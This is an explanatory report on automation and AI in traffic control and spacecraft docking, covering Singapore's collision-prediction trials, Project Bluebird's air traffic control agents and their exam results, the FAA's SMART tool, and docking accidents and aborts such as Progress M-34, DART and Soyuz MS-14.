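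For conflict alerts, the software compares the predicted tracks pair by pair, using the same CPA calculation as a ship's own system. For grounding alerts, it compares each track with the chart. Both checks can use fixed rules even when a learned model supplies the tracks, and both depend on correct data. For example, a ship that draws 14 metres would have half a metre under its keel over a bank with a charted depth of 13 metres and 1.5 metres of tide. If the crew forgot to update their AIS and it still shows the last voyage's draught of 11 metres, the software calculates a clearance of 3.5 metres and raises no alert.

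Anomaly detection looks for unusual behaviour, such as a ship that stops in a traffic lane. Fixed rules can cover the cases someone has thought to list. A learned model scores how rare a movement is in past data, so it can also flag cases that nobody listed. But rare movements are often harmless, and the model can miss dangerous behaviour that is common. If most ships go too fast in fog, for example, it treats speeding in fog as normal.

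*VTS-LLM* (2025) uses a language model to find vessels that an operator should watch. The operator types a question in ordinary words, and the model translates it into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The question might involve a local rule, such as a ban on very large oil tankers in a channel at certain hours. The model can write a valid query that doesn't match the question. If the query leaves out one class of tanker, the operator gets an incomplete list with no warning.

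Arrival scheduling is done hours ahead. A ship 120 nautical miles away at 15 knots will arrive in eight hours. If its berth won't be free for ten hours, it can slow to 12 knots, arrive on time and burn about a third less fuel, because fuel use per mile rises roughly with the square of speed. For a whole port, the software has to coordinate berths, pilots and tugs with the tides. A fixed-rule search can do this, using arrival times estimated by machine learning. Scheduling is probably the easiest of these tools to introduce, because a mistake usually causes a delay rather than a collision.

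### Singapore's five minutes

Singapore's port has more than 1,000 vessels in it at any time, and one enters or leaves every two or three minutes, according to GovInsider's *How Singapore's Maritime and Port Authority is crafting the vessel management system*. The port authority and the technology company Fujitsu ran a two-year field trial there of software that predicts collision risks. According to Fujitsu's own figures, published by PortNews, the software gave operators about five minutes of lead time to act and detected "hotspots", areas of growing risk, up to 15 minutes ahead.

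SMU's *Singapore waters continue to see drop in 'major incidents'* reports that a Singaporean minister, Lam Pin Min, described the benefit as "up to an extra five minutes". Five minutes on top of the existing warning time would be valuable, but five minutes in total might be too little for a large ship. In the earlier example of a remote operator taking over a ship, eight minutes passed between the alert and the end of the turn, and a VTS operator also has to call the ship by radio.

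A lead time also means little without a false-alarm rate. Suppose 1,000 pairs of vessels in the port are close enough to need checking, and the software checks each pair once a minute. That is 1.44 million checks a day. Even if only one check in 10,000 produces a false alarm, the operators get 144 a day, or one every ten minutes.

Prediction errors grow as the forecast looks further ahead. If a ship travelling at 12 knots is five degrees off its predicted course, it will be about 160 metres from its predicted position after five minutes and 480 metres after 15. Where ships routinely pass a few hundred metres apart, a 15-minute forecast can't distinguish a near miss from an ordinary passing. This may be why the longer forecast covers areas rather than pairs of ships.

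Progress since the field trial has been slow, and hotspot prediction was still at the prototype stage five years later. Fujitsu aimed to deliver a product by 2020, but the authorities wanted further tests before deciding whether to deploy it, according to Maritime Professional's *Fujitsu, MPA to Curb Ship Collisions*. In April 2024 the port authority chose three suppliers to build prototypes of a new traffic system over 15 months, as Shipping Australia's *Singapore to deploy A.I. to boost navigational safety* (2024) reported. One of them, Kongsberg Norcontrol, listed hotspot identification among its prototype's features in Kongsberg's *AI-Enabled Next Generation Vessel Traffic Management System in Singapore*.

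The European Maritime Safety Agency launched its first AI-supported pilot service for vessel monitoring in October 2023, according to its *Another step in the development of AI applications in IMS* (2023). The service is for many countries rather than a single port. The announcement was published at launch, too early to include measured lead times or false-alarm rates.

### IALA's guidance

IALA is revising an introduction to AI for its members. Its VTS Committee reviewed the draft in March 2026 and replied that it was unaware of any AI projects or studies in IALA's field (*Response to the review and update G1178*, 2026). By then, Singapore had been working on AI tools in this field for about seven years, which suggests that results from ports were not reaching the people who write the standards.

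The draft guideline on autonomous ships concerns waters where conventional, remotely operated and autonomous vessels mix, and it acknowledges that existing guidance doesn't fully cover such traffic. IALA's *Guidelines* lists six guidelines dated June 2026. They deal with subjects such as recruitment, remote training and digital communications, and none has AI or autonomous ships in its title.

A vessel traffic service (VTS) needs to know who will answer its radio call. On a crewless ship, this should be the master ashore or a remote operator. If the ship's link has failed, there may be nobody to answer, so the VTS needs to know in advance which fallback state the ship will enter in order to direct other traffic around it.

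### Project Bluebird's simulated airspace

Air traffic control provides a clearer test of software acting as a controller. Pilots must follow controllers' instructions, and aircraft in the airspace between airports must stay at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. New controllers also take an established exam.

Project Bluebird is a partnership between NATS, the main provider of UK air traffic control, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. It has built a simulation of the airspace that the London Area Control Centre handles. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulation. The real centre has 32 sectors, which it merges into five to 15 larger ones depending on traffic. One controller normally gives the instructions in each larger sector, often with a second who plans.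 In the simulation, a program called an agent can take the place of the controller who gives instructions. Agents can issue 11 kinds of instruction, such as a new heading, a level to climb to or a change of radio frequency.

The simulation reproduces the uncertainty that controllers face. Simulated pilots respond with a delay, and the agent receives a wind forecast but not the actual wind the aircraft fly in. A machine-learned model, built on standard aircraft physics and trained on past flights, varies how each aircraft climbs and descends.

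The same model can also produce a single best prediction. For one week of descents by Boeing 737-800s, its average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for the standard model. This is a large improvement, but if an error of 566 feet per minute lasts for two minutes, the error in predicted height exceeds the 1,000-foot vertical separation minimum.

The project has developed five mature agents, some of which use reinforcement learning. Of the two that took the exam, Hawk and Falcon, neither uses machine learning to choose its instructions. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from training material and interviews with controllers. Falcon describes each aircraft's route as a series of points and heights, tries many variations, and keeps those that best combine safety and efficiency.

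### The exam for trainee controllers

NATS teaches its new controllers the basics in a five-month course with about 30 practice exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) adapts this course for AI agents. Developers could use the practice exercises freely but not the exam exercises. In the exam, each agent controlled traffic for three 30-minute runs while an instructor watched and wrote a report. A certified assessor then gave the final grades.

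| Competency | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

A candidate has to be satisfactory in every category, so neither agent passed. Hawk improved between the rounds because its developers used the instructors' reports to change its rules, for instance by making it identify conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position sooner.

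According to the assessors' comments for both agents, aircraft always stayed the required distance apart, despite the failures in safety. But trainees also have to *ensure* separation, which means giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more. If one aircraft is climbing towards another's level, the controller clears it only to 1,000 feet below that level, and permits the rest of the climb once the two have passed. That way, the aircraft stay apart even if the radio fails. Mission planners apply the same principle to a spacecraft's approach to a station. The assessors noted six occasions on which Hawk failed to ensure separation, and one unsafe instruction.

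This strictness makes sense because 90 minutes of simulated traffic is far too short to measure safety by counting accidents. Even with no losses of separation in that time, the true rate could still be as high as two an hour (at the 95% confidence level). An instructor can learn much more from the same session by recognising bad habits.

But the grades depend on the instructors' judgment. To test how consistent the instructors were, Carvell and colleagues had at least seven of them score each of 19 recorded runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. The average correlation between the instructors' rankings was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The team calls this agreement strong, though moderate seems fairer. The instructors were at least as consistent when scoring agents as when scoring people.

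Richard Cannon, who leads the research at NATS, said in CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI* that one agent failed because it lacked processing power, not because of its method. The team had limited how far ahead the agent could plan so that it could keep up with the exam in real time. That limit may explain weak planning, but it doesn't fully explain Falcon's poor grade for controlling, which Carvell and colleagues attribute to its tendency to choose highly optimised paths over orderly, repeatable ones.

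Pepper and colleagues describe Hawk as close to a passing grade, but only on the first exam that trainees take in the simulator. The version of the exam for software leaves out radio communication and human factors, and handover agreements with other sectors were fixed in advance.

Later observations were less favourable. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked working controllers to comment aloud while they watched Hawk and Falcon handle simulated traffic. The display marked the other aircraft that an agent was taking into account. In one case Hawk took into account a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one, but the gap was closing at only 12 knots, or one nautical mile every five minutes, and the controllers considered it irrelevant. They often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling, and became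 more negative when an agent repeated a mistake. The findings are preliminary, but they show that a controller can understand an agent's behaviour and still not trust it.

Karp and Iannotta reported in Aerospace America that the project also planned a trial with live data for 2026. An agent would receive real flight data through a one-way connection and instruct only simulated copies of the aircraft, and the researchers would compare its decisions with those of the controllers on duty. The trial can't endanger anyone, but the comparison becomes harder as the trial goes on, because once the agent turns an aircraft that the human controller left alone, the two are managing different traffic.

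### What software may do in live traffic

According to Carvell and colleagues, no operational system automated air traffic controllers' decisions in January 2026. The controllers' tools predicted flight paths and flagged conflicts but didn't suggest what to do about them. New systems have since come into use for planning, but people are still responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

| System | What it may do | Who decides |
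|---|---|---|
| Conflict detection in control centres | Predict flight paths and flag conflicts | Controller |
| SMART (United States) | Recommend changes to routes and schedules | Local air traffic managers |
| Contrail trial (North Atlantic) | Forecast where lasting contrails will form | Controller |
| ARGOS (EUROCONTROL prototype) | Intended to propose solutions and carry out some itself | Not in operation in January 2026 |
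| Bluebird agents | Instruct simulated aircraft | No authority over real aircraft |

SMART is the largest of these. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using it for three airports around Washington on 21 September 2026, and by 11 November was extending it to the airspace of all 22 centres that handle aircraft between airports (Pope, 2026, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route centers*). It uses predictive AI and 200 streams of data on weather, traffic and staffing to anticipate congestion. The FAA says SMART cannot replace controllers or "take over control of an aircraft" (MeriTalk, *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*). Its purpose is to reduce delays, not to improve safety, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*.

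The FAA credits SMART with helping to reroute 180 flights around Washington over seven weeks, or fewer than four a day, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. *FAA expands AI tool to airspace of 22 US centers* (UA.News, 2026) summarises an AeroTime article that gives these figures. The saving is an estimate, because nobody can observe how long each flight would have taken on its original route, and it leaves out any delay to other aircraft.

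The controllers' union had no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). In October more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA how it had tested the system for safety and trained its staff. UA.News reports that the FAA's 10 November update, which announced the expansion, addressed neither question.

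The Week's *Operation Blue Skies* describes a contrail trial over the eastern North Atlantic that covers evenings and nights in the winters of 2026–27 and 2027–28. Google forecasts where lasting contrails will form, and controllers direct pilots to climb or descend about 2,000 feet to avoid those areas.

ARGOS, a system for EUROCONTROL's centre in Maastricht, would come closest to giving instructions by itself. According to EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet*, it is meant to propose the best solutions to controllers and to carry them out itself under certain conditions, such as night traffic. The initial requirements in EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS* call for a larger gap between aircraft the further ahead the system predicts, to allow for errors: five nautical miles now, six in one minute and eight in eight minutes. Carvell and colleagues note that ARGOS uses fixed rules, so it is not a machine-learned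 system.

### Controllers who lose practice

Air traffic controllers already treat their tools with caution. In *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed work in two UK operations rooms and found that controllers compare tools with one another, learn from colleagues when a tool is likely to be wrong, and never rely on tools alone. This requires knowing what a good answer looks like, which controllers learn by controlling traffic.

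An agent could recommend instructions to a controller, or it could control the sector while a person supervises. Controllers are more likely to lose skill if they only supervise. In the UK, they have to control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified for a sector. If a controller spends 120 hours a month at the desk and an agent does the controlling for 90% of that time, the controller does only 12 hours, two short of the minimum.

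The minimum is set in hours, regardless of difficulty, so a controller could meet it with fourteen quiet hours and still be unprepared for a storm. Automating quiet traffic, as ARGOS intends, at least leaves people the demanding work that keeps them skilled. But if a quiet night suddenly becomes complicated, the controller has to take over a sector they have not been following. Procter and Rouncefield suggest rotating roles and continuing hands-on work. However, each hour a person spends controlling traffic for practice reduces the labour the agent was supposed to save.

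### Automated vehicles that react to one another

In July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. Both carried fixed-rule collision-avoidance systems, which coordinated with each other and correctly issued an order to climb to one crew and an order to descend to the other. The controller, who didn't know this, told the crew with the climb order to descend. That crew followed the controller and the other followed its onboard system, so both aircraft descended. Aviation authorities later stated explicitly that the onboard system's orders take priority over the controller's.

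Ships have no comparable system for coordinating their manoeuvres. If a VTS asks an automated ship to slow down just as the ship's own software turns to avoid another vessel, someone must have decided beforehand which takes priority. Two automated ships could also react to each other in a loop, each slowing down to let the other pass, detecting that the other has slowed, and speeding up again. Designers can reduce this risk by making the software keep to a manoeuvre once it has begun, and by having ships transmit their intended routes.

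*An Outlook on the Future Marine Traffic Management System for Autonomous Ships* (2022) proposes a shore centre that coordinates traffic, while each ship keeps its own collision avoidance in case the centre fails. This backup is sensible, but a ship departs from the centre's plan whenever it avoids a collision by itself. The centre then has to revise the plan for nearby ships, possibly before they have carried out their previous instructions.

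A single program that controls all the traffic avoids some of this. Falcon, for example, optimises an aircraft's plan together with the plans of all the other aircraft that affect it. This works inside one sector, but at the boundary the program depends on agreements with whoever controls the next sector. Bluebird's developers intend to test another agent on chains of conflicts among several aircraft, according to *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026).

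### One fault across a whole area

A fault in shared software can disrupt flights across a country, far beyond the one sector that a bad controller affects. On 28 August 2023 the NATS system that processes flight plans received a plan containing two different places with the same code. The software, which didn't use machine learning, couldn't interpret the plan and shut itself down to avoid passing wrong data to controllers. The backup ran the same logic on the same plan and shut down too. A second copy of a program protects against a broken computer but not against a mistake in the program. Controllers could still see the aircraft and keep them apart, but NATS had to cut the number of flights sharply, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

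Hardware failures can have the same effect. FedScoop reports that on the day SMART launched, a construction crew in New Jersey cut a fibre-optic line and the FAA paused flights across the US Northeast.

These failures were obvious, but a learned forecasting system can also keep running while producing wrong forecasts. If SMART misjudged how a line of storms would move, it could recommend poor routes to many centres at once, all consistent with one another. Local managers can reject these recommendations, but they are likely to notice the error only if they also have a weather forecast from another source.

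## Automated docking at space stations

NASA plans for engine failure when a new spacecraft visits the International Space Station (ISS). For most of the approach, the craft must stay on a path that would miss the station even if its engines never fired again. The software that flies these paths is mostly conventional guidance that follows rules engineers wrote.

### One approach from orbit to contact

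Cargo Dragon, SpaceX's uncrewed supply ship, approaches the port at the front of the ISS in the following stages. The distances are typical and vary between missions.

| Stage | What the craft measures | What its software decides | Who gives the go-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phasing, from hundreds of kilometres away | Its position by GPS, its orientation by star tracker | How to carry out each planned engine burn | SpaceX's control centre |
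| Entry into the approach ellipsoid, 1 to 2 km away | Its position relative to the station, from GPS receivers on both | Corrections to each burn | SpaceX and NASA's control centre in Houston |
| Hold 400 m below the station | The same, with lasers and thermal cameras taking over | How to stay in place | SpaceX and Houston |
| Hold 220 m in front of the station | Distance, direction and closing speed, by laser and thermal camera | Whether it is lined up with the port | SpaceX and Houston |
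| Final corridor, with a hold at 20 m | The same, more precisely | Small thruster firings to stay on the line | SpaceX and Houston |
| Contact, at about ten centimetres a second or less | Contact with the docking ring | When to switch off thrusters and close latches | Nobody (the last go-ahead came at 20 m) |

During phasing, Dragon flies lower than the station because lower orbits are faster. It gains about 9.4 kilometres per orbit for every kilometre it is below the station. A craft 470 kilometres behind the station and five kilometres below it would catch up in ten orbits, or about 15 hours.

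*From Where did the Visiting Vehicle Requirements Come* (Lane, 2015), a set of NASA slides, lists "off-set targeting" among the elements of a safe approach. This means that an approaching craft aims its burns at a point some distance from the station, because small errors in a burn grow over time. A burn that is one centimetre per second too strong puts the craft about 170 metres off course after one orbit and 2.6 kilometres off after a day.

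The approach ellipsoid is an imaginary egg-shaped region around the station, four kilometres long and two kilometres across. Until a craft has permission to enter, its path must stay safe for 24 hours without further burns. Lane describes its size as a compromise. A large ellipsoid gives a wide safety margin but uses a lot of space, while a small one leaves too little room to establish radio contact and switch between sensors.

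The ellipsoid also determines who is in charge. In 1994 the station programme let visiting vehicles operate from their own control centres, which left two teams responsible for one encounter. Lane argues in his slides that the command structure must be unified at some point, and that joint operations should start well before the critical event. NASA's *ISS Crew Transportation and Services Requirements Document* (2017) gives Houston final authority to protect the station, the spacecraft and both crews. A crewed craft may begin its final approach only after both the spacecraft and Houston approve.

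The keep-out sphere lies inside the ellipsoid and has a radius of 200 metres. Relative GPS stops being useful at about this distance, partly because the station's structure blocks the satellite signals. Farther out, the craft fires its engine, coasts and then corrects its course, but close in it makes frequent small firings to follow a straight line within a corridor that narrows towards the port. A corridor extending ten degrees either side of the docking axis, for example, allows the craft to be 35 metres off the axis at 200 metres, but only 3.5 metres off at 20 metres.

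Northrop Grumman's Cygnus, which the station's robotic arm captures, stops about ten metres below the station and turns off its thrusters. If it is at rest then, it drifts only about 20 centimetres in the next 90 seconds.

### Coasting, holding, retreating and aborting

The direction of approach affects passive safety, which is a craft's ability to miss the station without engine power. In the earlier example, a craft 200 metres behind the station and closing at ten centimetres a second coasted about 40 metres closer before it fell back. A craft coasting from the same distance directly below, at the same speed, rises only six or seven metres before it sinks and moves ahead. After one orbit it is about 7.5 kilometres in front of the station.

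Close to the port, neither direction is safe at that speed, so the craft needs an active response:

- In a *hold*, it stops and stays at a fixed distance, which requires working navigation and thrusters.
- In a *retreat*, it backs out along the corridor to an earlier hold point, which requires the same equipment.
- In an *abort*, it makes a burn that planners prepared beforehand and leaves on a path that is safe for at least a day. It needs thrusters and a known orientation, but it can manage without an accurate distance.

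The onboard software can start these responses itself. In February 2017 a cargo Dragon broke off its approach about 1.2 kilometres from the station because of a wrong value in its navigation data, and arrived safely the next day. The control centres and the station's crew can also order a stop. At ten centimetres a second, the last 20 metres take more than three minutes, so a person watching the cameras has a realistic chance to react.

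NASA's 2017 requirements also cover failed attempts. A crewed craft that can't dock backs out a short distance and tries again. If that fails, it leaves on a collision-free path and returns the next day for a final attempt. If that fails too, the crew go home. The crew must be able to override the automation, except where the override would directly cause a catastrophe. These exceptions must be worked out before the flight. Switching off the thrusters is harmless in the outer ellipsoid, but doing so five metres from the port could cause a collision.

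### After one failure, and after two

The ISS programme generally requires that no combination of two failures or operator errors can destroy the station or kill its crew. The second failure is harder to handle than the first. For example, if three computers run the approach and one gives a wrong answer, the other two outvote it. If one of those two then fails as well, they disagree, and a vote can't settle which is right.

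Europe's Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV), which flew to the ISS five times between 2008 and 2014, used a separate pair of computers to monitor its approach. They ran different, simpler software and could move the craft away from the station if the three main computers failed. This was an early runtime monitor, a checked component that monitors a more complex controller.

A second sensor helps less if both can fail together, as a ship's radar and cameras can. If a laser and a camera each give a wrong distance on one approach in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both are wrong on one in a million. But if a tenth of the errors come from a shared cause, such as sunlight glinting off the station, both are wrong on about one in 10,000. According to Lane, the two requirements that NASA and the builders of visiting vehicles discussed most were monitoring by the crew and a second source of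 distance and closing speed.

The rules in NASA's *Interface Definition Document (IDD) for International Space Station (ISS) Visiting Vehicles (VVs)* (2000) don't cover the Space Shuttle or Russia's Soyuz and Progress, which already had their own docking systems.

### Radio, lasers and hand controllers

| Vehicle | Main sensors near the station | Who can fly it by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Progress (Russia, cargo) | Kurs radio system | Station crew, using TORU |
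| Soyuz (Russia, crewed) | Kurs radio system | Crew on board |
| Dragon (United States) | Lasers and cameras | Crew on board, if there is one |
| ATV (Europe, cargo, retired) | Laser pulses reflected by the station | Nobody (the station crew could stop it) |
| Shenzhou and Tianzhou (China) | Microwave radar, lasers and cameras | Crew on board, or the station crew for Tianzhou |

With Kurs, the arriving craft and the station exchange radio signals. The signals' delay gives the distance, their change in frequency gives the closing speed, and comparing them at several antennas gives the direction. Kurs works over long distances and in darkness, but it needs working electronics on both the craft and the station.

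TORU is the manual docking backup for Progress cargo ships. A cosmonaut inside the station steers the ship with two hand controllers while watching a television picture from it. The cosmonaut can see where the station is, but its distance is much harder to judge.

Dragon and ATV use optical sensors in the last few hundred metres. Their lasers can use simple reflectors on the station that need no power, but other surfaces also reflect the light. On Dragon's first visit, in May 2012, stray reflections from the Japanese laboratory interfered with its laser sensors. Controllers had the craft back away and narrowed the sensors' field of view before it resumed its approach.

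Docking is also automatic at China's Tiangong station. The cargo ship Tianzhou-5 arrived in 2022 a little over two hours after launch. Earlier that year, astronauts aboard the station had steered Tianzhou-2 remotely to test a manual control system, China's counterpart to TORU.

Published descriptions of these systems don't include a trained network that chooses the thruster firings. Companies publish little about their camera processing, so whether it uses trained networks is harder to judge.

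### Progress M-34 and the missing distance

On 25 June 1997 the uncrewed cargo ship Progress M-34 struck the Russian station Mir and punctured its Spektr module. Mir's commander, Vasily Tsibliyev, was steering the ship with TORU at the time. *Collision in space*, a human-factors analysis of the accident, estimates that the crew had about 28 minutes before they would have had to abandon the station. The crew sealed off the module in about 11 minutes.

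Russia was testing manual docking because it could no longer afford Kurs, which came from Ukraine, according to NASA's *Mir-Progress Collision*. A similar test in March had ended in a near miss when Tsibliyev's television picture failed. One suspected cause was interference from the Kurs radar, so controllers turned Kurs off for the June test. This also deprived Tsibliyev of his distance readings, according to *Collision in space*. Cosmonauts had taken manual control only within 200 metres of the station until the March test, which began at eight kilometres. In June, Tsibliyev took control at six kilometres, with the craft closing at an estimated 6.5 metres a second instead of the planned 5.0.

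Tsibliyev had to judge the speed from how fast Mir grew on the screen. At a distance of two kilometres, the image grows by 5% in 19 seconds at the planned speed and in 15 seconds at the higher speed. That difference would be hard to see even on a good screen. Tsibliyev's image of Mir was blurred, with clouds moving behind it, and he had had two days of rest in four months.

He realised the craft was moving too fast when it was about 250 metres away, roughly a minute before it hit at about three metres a second. If he braked steadily, it was moving at a little over five metres a second when he began braking and needed about 365 metres to stop.

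A Russian commission found Tsibliyev and the flight engineer, Alexander Lazutkin, culpable "beyond any doubt", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Beleaguered Mir Crewmen May Be Fined in Accident* (1997). Valery Ryumin of Energia, the company that ran Mir, also put most of the blame on the commander for braking late and failing to cancel the sideways motion. But Ryumin admitted that Energia had not used every available instrument to monitor the approach, in remarks published in Cowing's *Valery Ryumin's comments at the STS-86 FRR (Flight Readiness Review)* (1997). Energia had also agreed to leave the flight engineer out of the operation.

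Tsibliyev's piloting was the immediate cause, but the accident is poor evidence that people dock worse than automation, because the people who planned the test had switched the automation off. Some cosmonauts who later tried a similar approach in a simulator also missed the port or hit the station, although many of those runs used a craft that was harder to control than the real one. *Collision in space* reports that in NASA's simulations the craft missed Mir in many of the alternative scenarios, including one in which Tsibliyev did nothing at the end. The approach had aimed at a point about a kilometre behind the station, so it probably still had some passive safety, but he had no display that could have shown him that he should leave the controls alone.

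### DART's confident mistake

NASA intended its DART spacecraft to demonstrate an automated rendezvous without human control. On 15 April 2005 it flew towards an old communications satellite, MUBLCOM, and hit it less than 11 hours into the mission. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* traces the collision to fixed-rule navigation software.

The software compared its own estimate of position and speed with readings from its sensors. When the two differed too much, it reset the estimate using fresh values from the main GPS receiver. But the receiver's speed reading was always wrong by about 0.6 metres per second, which adds up to 108 metres in three minutes if uncorrected. After each reset the estimate drifted again and triggered another reset, about once every three minutes. The craft kept firing its thrusters to correct errors that existed only in its software.

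The filter might have recovered if it had given the sensor readings more weight. Engineers had lowered that weight late in development, and, under pressure to launch on time, nobody tested the change properly. Testing had also missed the faulty speed reading because the simulated GPS receiver measured speed perfectly. Most of the team didn't know the software used that reading.

DART's laser sensor could have given the correct distance, but only after the craft passed through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 metres in radius, located 200 metres behind the satellite. DART missed the sphere by less than two metres, so it continued with only the direction to the satellite, which it tracked accurately. It hit the satellite at 1.5 metres a second, while its software calculated that the craft was 130 metres away and backing off.

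The collision-avoidance function used the same wrong navigation data, so it had no effect when it activated 83 seconds before impact. The investigators therefore recommended that future craft detect imminent collisions by a means completely independent of their main navigation sensors. They also criticised the failure analysis because it covered sensors that stopped working but not sensors that kept working badly.

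Automation was clearly the weaker part of the DART mission, though every fault in it came from a decision people made or something they overlooked. Operators on the ground noticed the odd navigation data and the high fuel use, but DART had no means of receiving commands, because its designers thought this suited a demonstration of autonomy better. Even with a command link, the operators might not have ordered the craft away soon enough, because they didn't know at the time that it had hit anything.

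### When Kurs fails

On 24 August 2019 Soyuz MS-14 arrived at the ISS on a test flight with a humanoid robot and no crew. According to Spaceflight Now's *Soyuz docking aborted at International Space Station*, it couldn't lock on to its docking target from about 100 metres away (TASS put the distance at 60). NASASpaceflight (2019) reported that the station's cosmonauts lost sight of the craft and had to look for it through a window, but nobody had commanded the final approach, so it wasn't closing on the station. The station's commander, Alexey Ovchinin, ordered an abort. NASA described the resulting path as safe, and it would bring the craft back near the station after 24 and 48 hours.

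SpacePolicyOnline's *Soyuz MS-14 Docking Aborted, Will Try Again on Tuesday (Moscow Time)* (2019) reported that the fault was in an amplifier on the station's side of Kurs, not in the new equipment that the Soyuz was testing. Normally, a crew inside a Soyuz can take over by hand. MS-14 had no crew and no TORU, so the cosmonauts could send it away but couldn't bring it in. SpaceNews reported a plan for cosmonaut Alexander Skvortsov to move another Soyuz by hand to the port with the failed amplifier. That freed a port with working Kurs equipment, and MS-14 docked there automatically on 27 August. The automation and the people had both behaved safely, but the design was weak because it had no alternative to Kurs for the last hundred metres.

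A similar failure in March 2026 was easier to solve. One of the two Kurs antennas on the cargo ship Progress MS-33, which NASA calls Progress 94, failed to deploy after launch. Two days later, cosmonaut Sergey Kud-Sverchkov used TORU to dock the ship six minutes after the planned time given in NASA's *Progress Cargo Craft Launches to Resupply Station Crew* (2026). NASA's *Progress Cargo Craft Docks to Station Resupplying Crew* (2026) reported about three tons of supplies aboard.

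Here a person made up for broken automation, using the same kind of system as Tsibliyev but in much better circumstances. Kud-Sverchkov had two days' notice, whereas the remote ship operators described earlier might have minutes. Oleg Kononenko, quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Russian Spacecraft Antenna Problem Forces Manual Docking with ISS* (2026), says cosmonauts also practise manual approaches regularly. Tsibliyev's last simulator session had been four months before the collision. This success shows the value of keeping the backup and the skill to use it, though one case can't show how often manual docking would fail.

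### Cygnus XL and the cautious safeguard

The first Cygnus XL, a larger version of Northrop Grumman's cargo ship, was on its way to the ISS on 16 September 2025 when its main engine stopped early during two burns. Engineers found that the engine was fine. NASA blamed a "conservative safeguard" in the software settings, which had triggered an early warning and shut the engine down. The craft reached the station on 18 September, a day late.

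Accounts of the remedy differ. NASA reported that the teams adjusted the length of the burns, while Spaceflight Now's *NG-23* reported that engineers adjusted the sensitivity of the fault-detection software. The engineers may have done both. The difference matters for safety because a less sensitive safeguard is slower to catch a real fault, while changing the burns can leave the safeguard as it was.

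The software was the weaker part, and people on the ground corrected it. But its error was safe at that stage of the flight, because a craft that stops its engine far from the station only arrives late. During a retreat from 20 metres, however, a false alarm that shut down the thrusters could cause the collision that the retreat was meant to prevent. A sensible limit for a safeguard therefore depends on where the craft is, and may need to be more tolerant close to the station.

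### Learned guidance for rendezvous

Machine learning can do little to improve routine docking at a space station, because the station holds still, has a precisely known shape and can carry reflectors. The need is greater with a dead satellite that tumbles and was not designed for docking. A trained network could estimate such a satellite's position and orientation from camera images.

In 2019, the European Space Agency and Stanford University ran a competition to estimate a satellite's position and orientation from images. Developers trained their networks on computer-generated images, and the winning entry's errors were many times larger on photographs of a physical model than on computer-generated images. During docking, a one-degree error in estimating which way the port faces will put the craft 35 centimetres to one side at a distance of 20 metres. Modern ports tolerate about ten centimetres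 of misalignment at contact. The craft can correct the offset as it gets closer, provided that the estimate improves.

In 2024 Guffanti, Gammelli and colleagues at Stanford applied learning to the choice of path. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on efficient simulated rendezvous. The network proposes a path, and a conventional optimiser then adjusts it until it satisfies all the limits. In simulation, this saved fuel and reduced the number of adjustments. Because the optimiser runs last, a poor proposal should waste time or fuel rather than reduce safety.

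In 2021, Hovell and Ulrich, at Carleton University in Canada, used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to choose a spacecraft's velocity, while a conventional controller worked out the thruster firings. The network was trained only in simulation, and it performed about as well there as on real platforms that floated on a cushion of air above a flat table. This was a good test of moving from simulation to hardware, but not of safety in orbit. A spacecraft that loses thrust follows a curve that may bring it back toward its target, rather than coasting in a straight line as a platform does on the table.

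Passive safety could make a learned planner easier to supervise. Whatever system proposes a burn, a short fixed-rule program can calculate where the craft would coast afterwards and reject the burn if that path enters the keep-out sphere within 24 hours. In the final corridor, the program would instead have to check that the craft could still retreat. Both checks rely on the craft's estimated position and speed, and with the data that DART had, the program would have approved the path to the collision. It would therefore need a source for these estimates that the planner doesn't share.

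## AI and automatic control inside a space station

After a spacecraft docks, the station's software has to steer the combined structure. On the ISS, this software keeps about 420 tonnes of modules and solar panels pointing the right way and runs the power, cooling and air. It follows rules that engineers wrote. The best-documented uses of machine learning to move anything aboard are two 2025 experiments in which neural networks helped steer a small flying robot.

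### What the station's software runs

| System | What the software does by itself | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude (which way the station points) | Tilts four heavy spinning gyroscopes to turn the station, and fires thrusters when the gyroscopes reach their limit | Houston and Moscow plan large turns and hand control to each other |
| Power | Turns the solar panels towards the Sun, charges batteries and switches off equipment if power runs short | Houston decides which equipment matters most |
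| Cooling | Pumps water and ammonia through loops, and shuts a loop down at set temperatures | Houston reroutes the cooling, and the crew replace broken pumps |
| Air | Removes carbon dioxide, monitors pressure and stops fans when it detects smoke | The crew fight fires, look for leaks and close hatches |

Flight controllers on the ground send most of the commands, because a crew of seven has little time to watch thousands of readings. The crew takes the lead in a fire, a leak or a release of toxic gas, when they must respond within minutes and someone has to close a hatch. In January 2015, readings suggested that ammonia was leaking into the American side of the station, so the crew moved to the Russian side and sealed it off. Controllers later traced the readings to a faulty computer relay box. The false alarm took up most of a working day, but ignoring a real leak would have been much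 worse.

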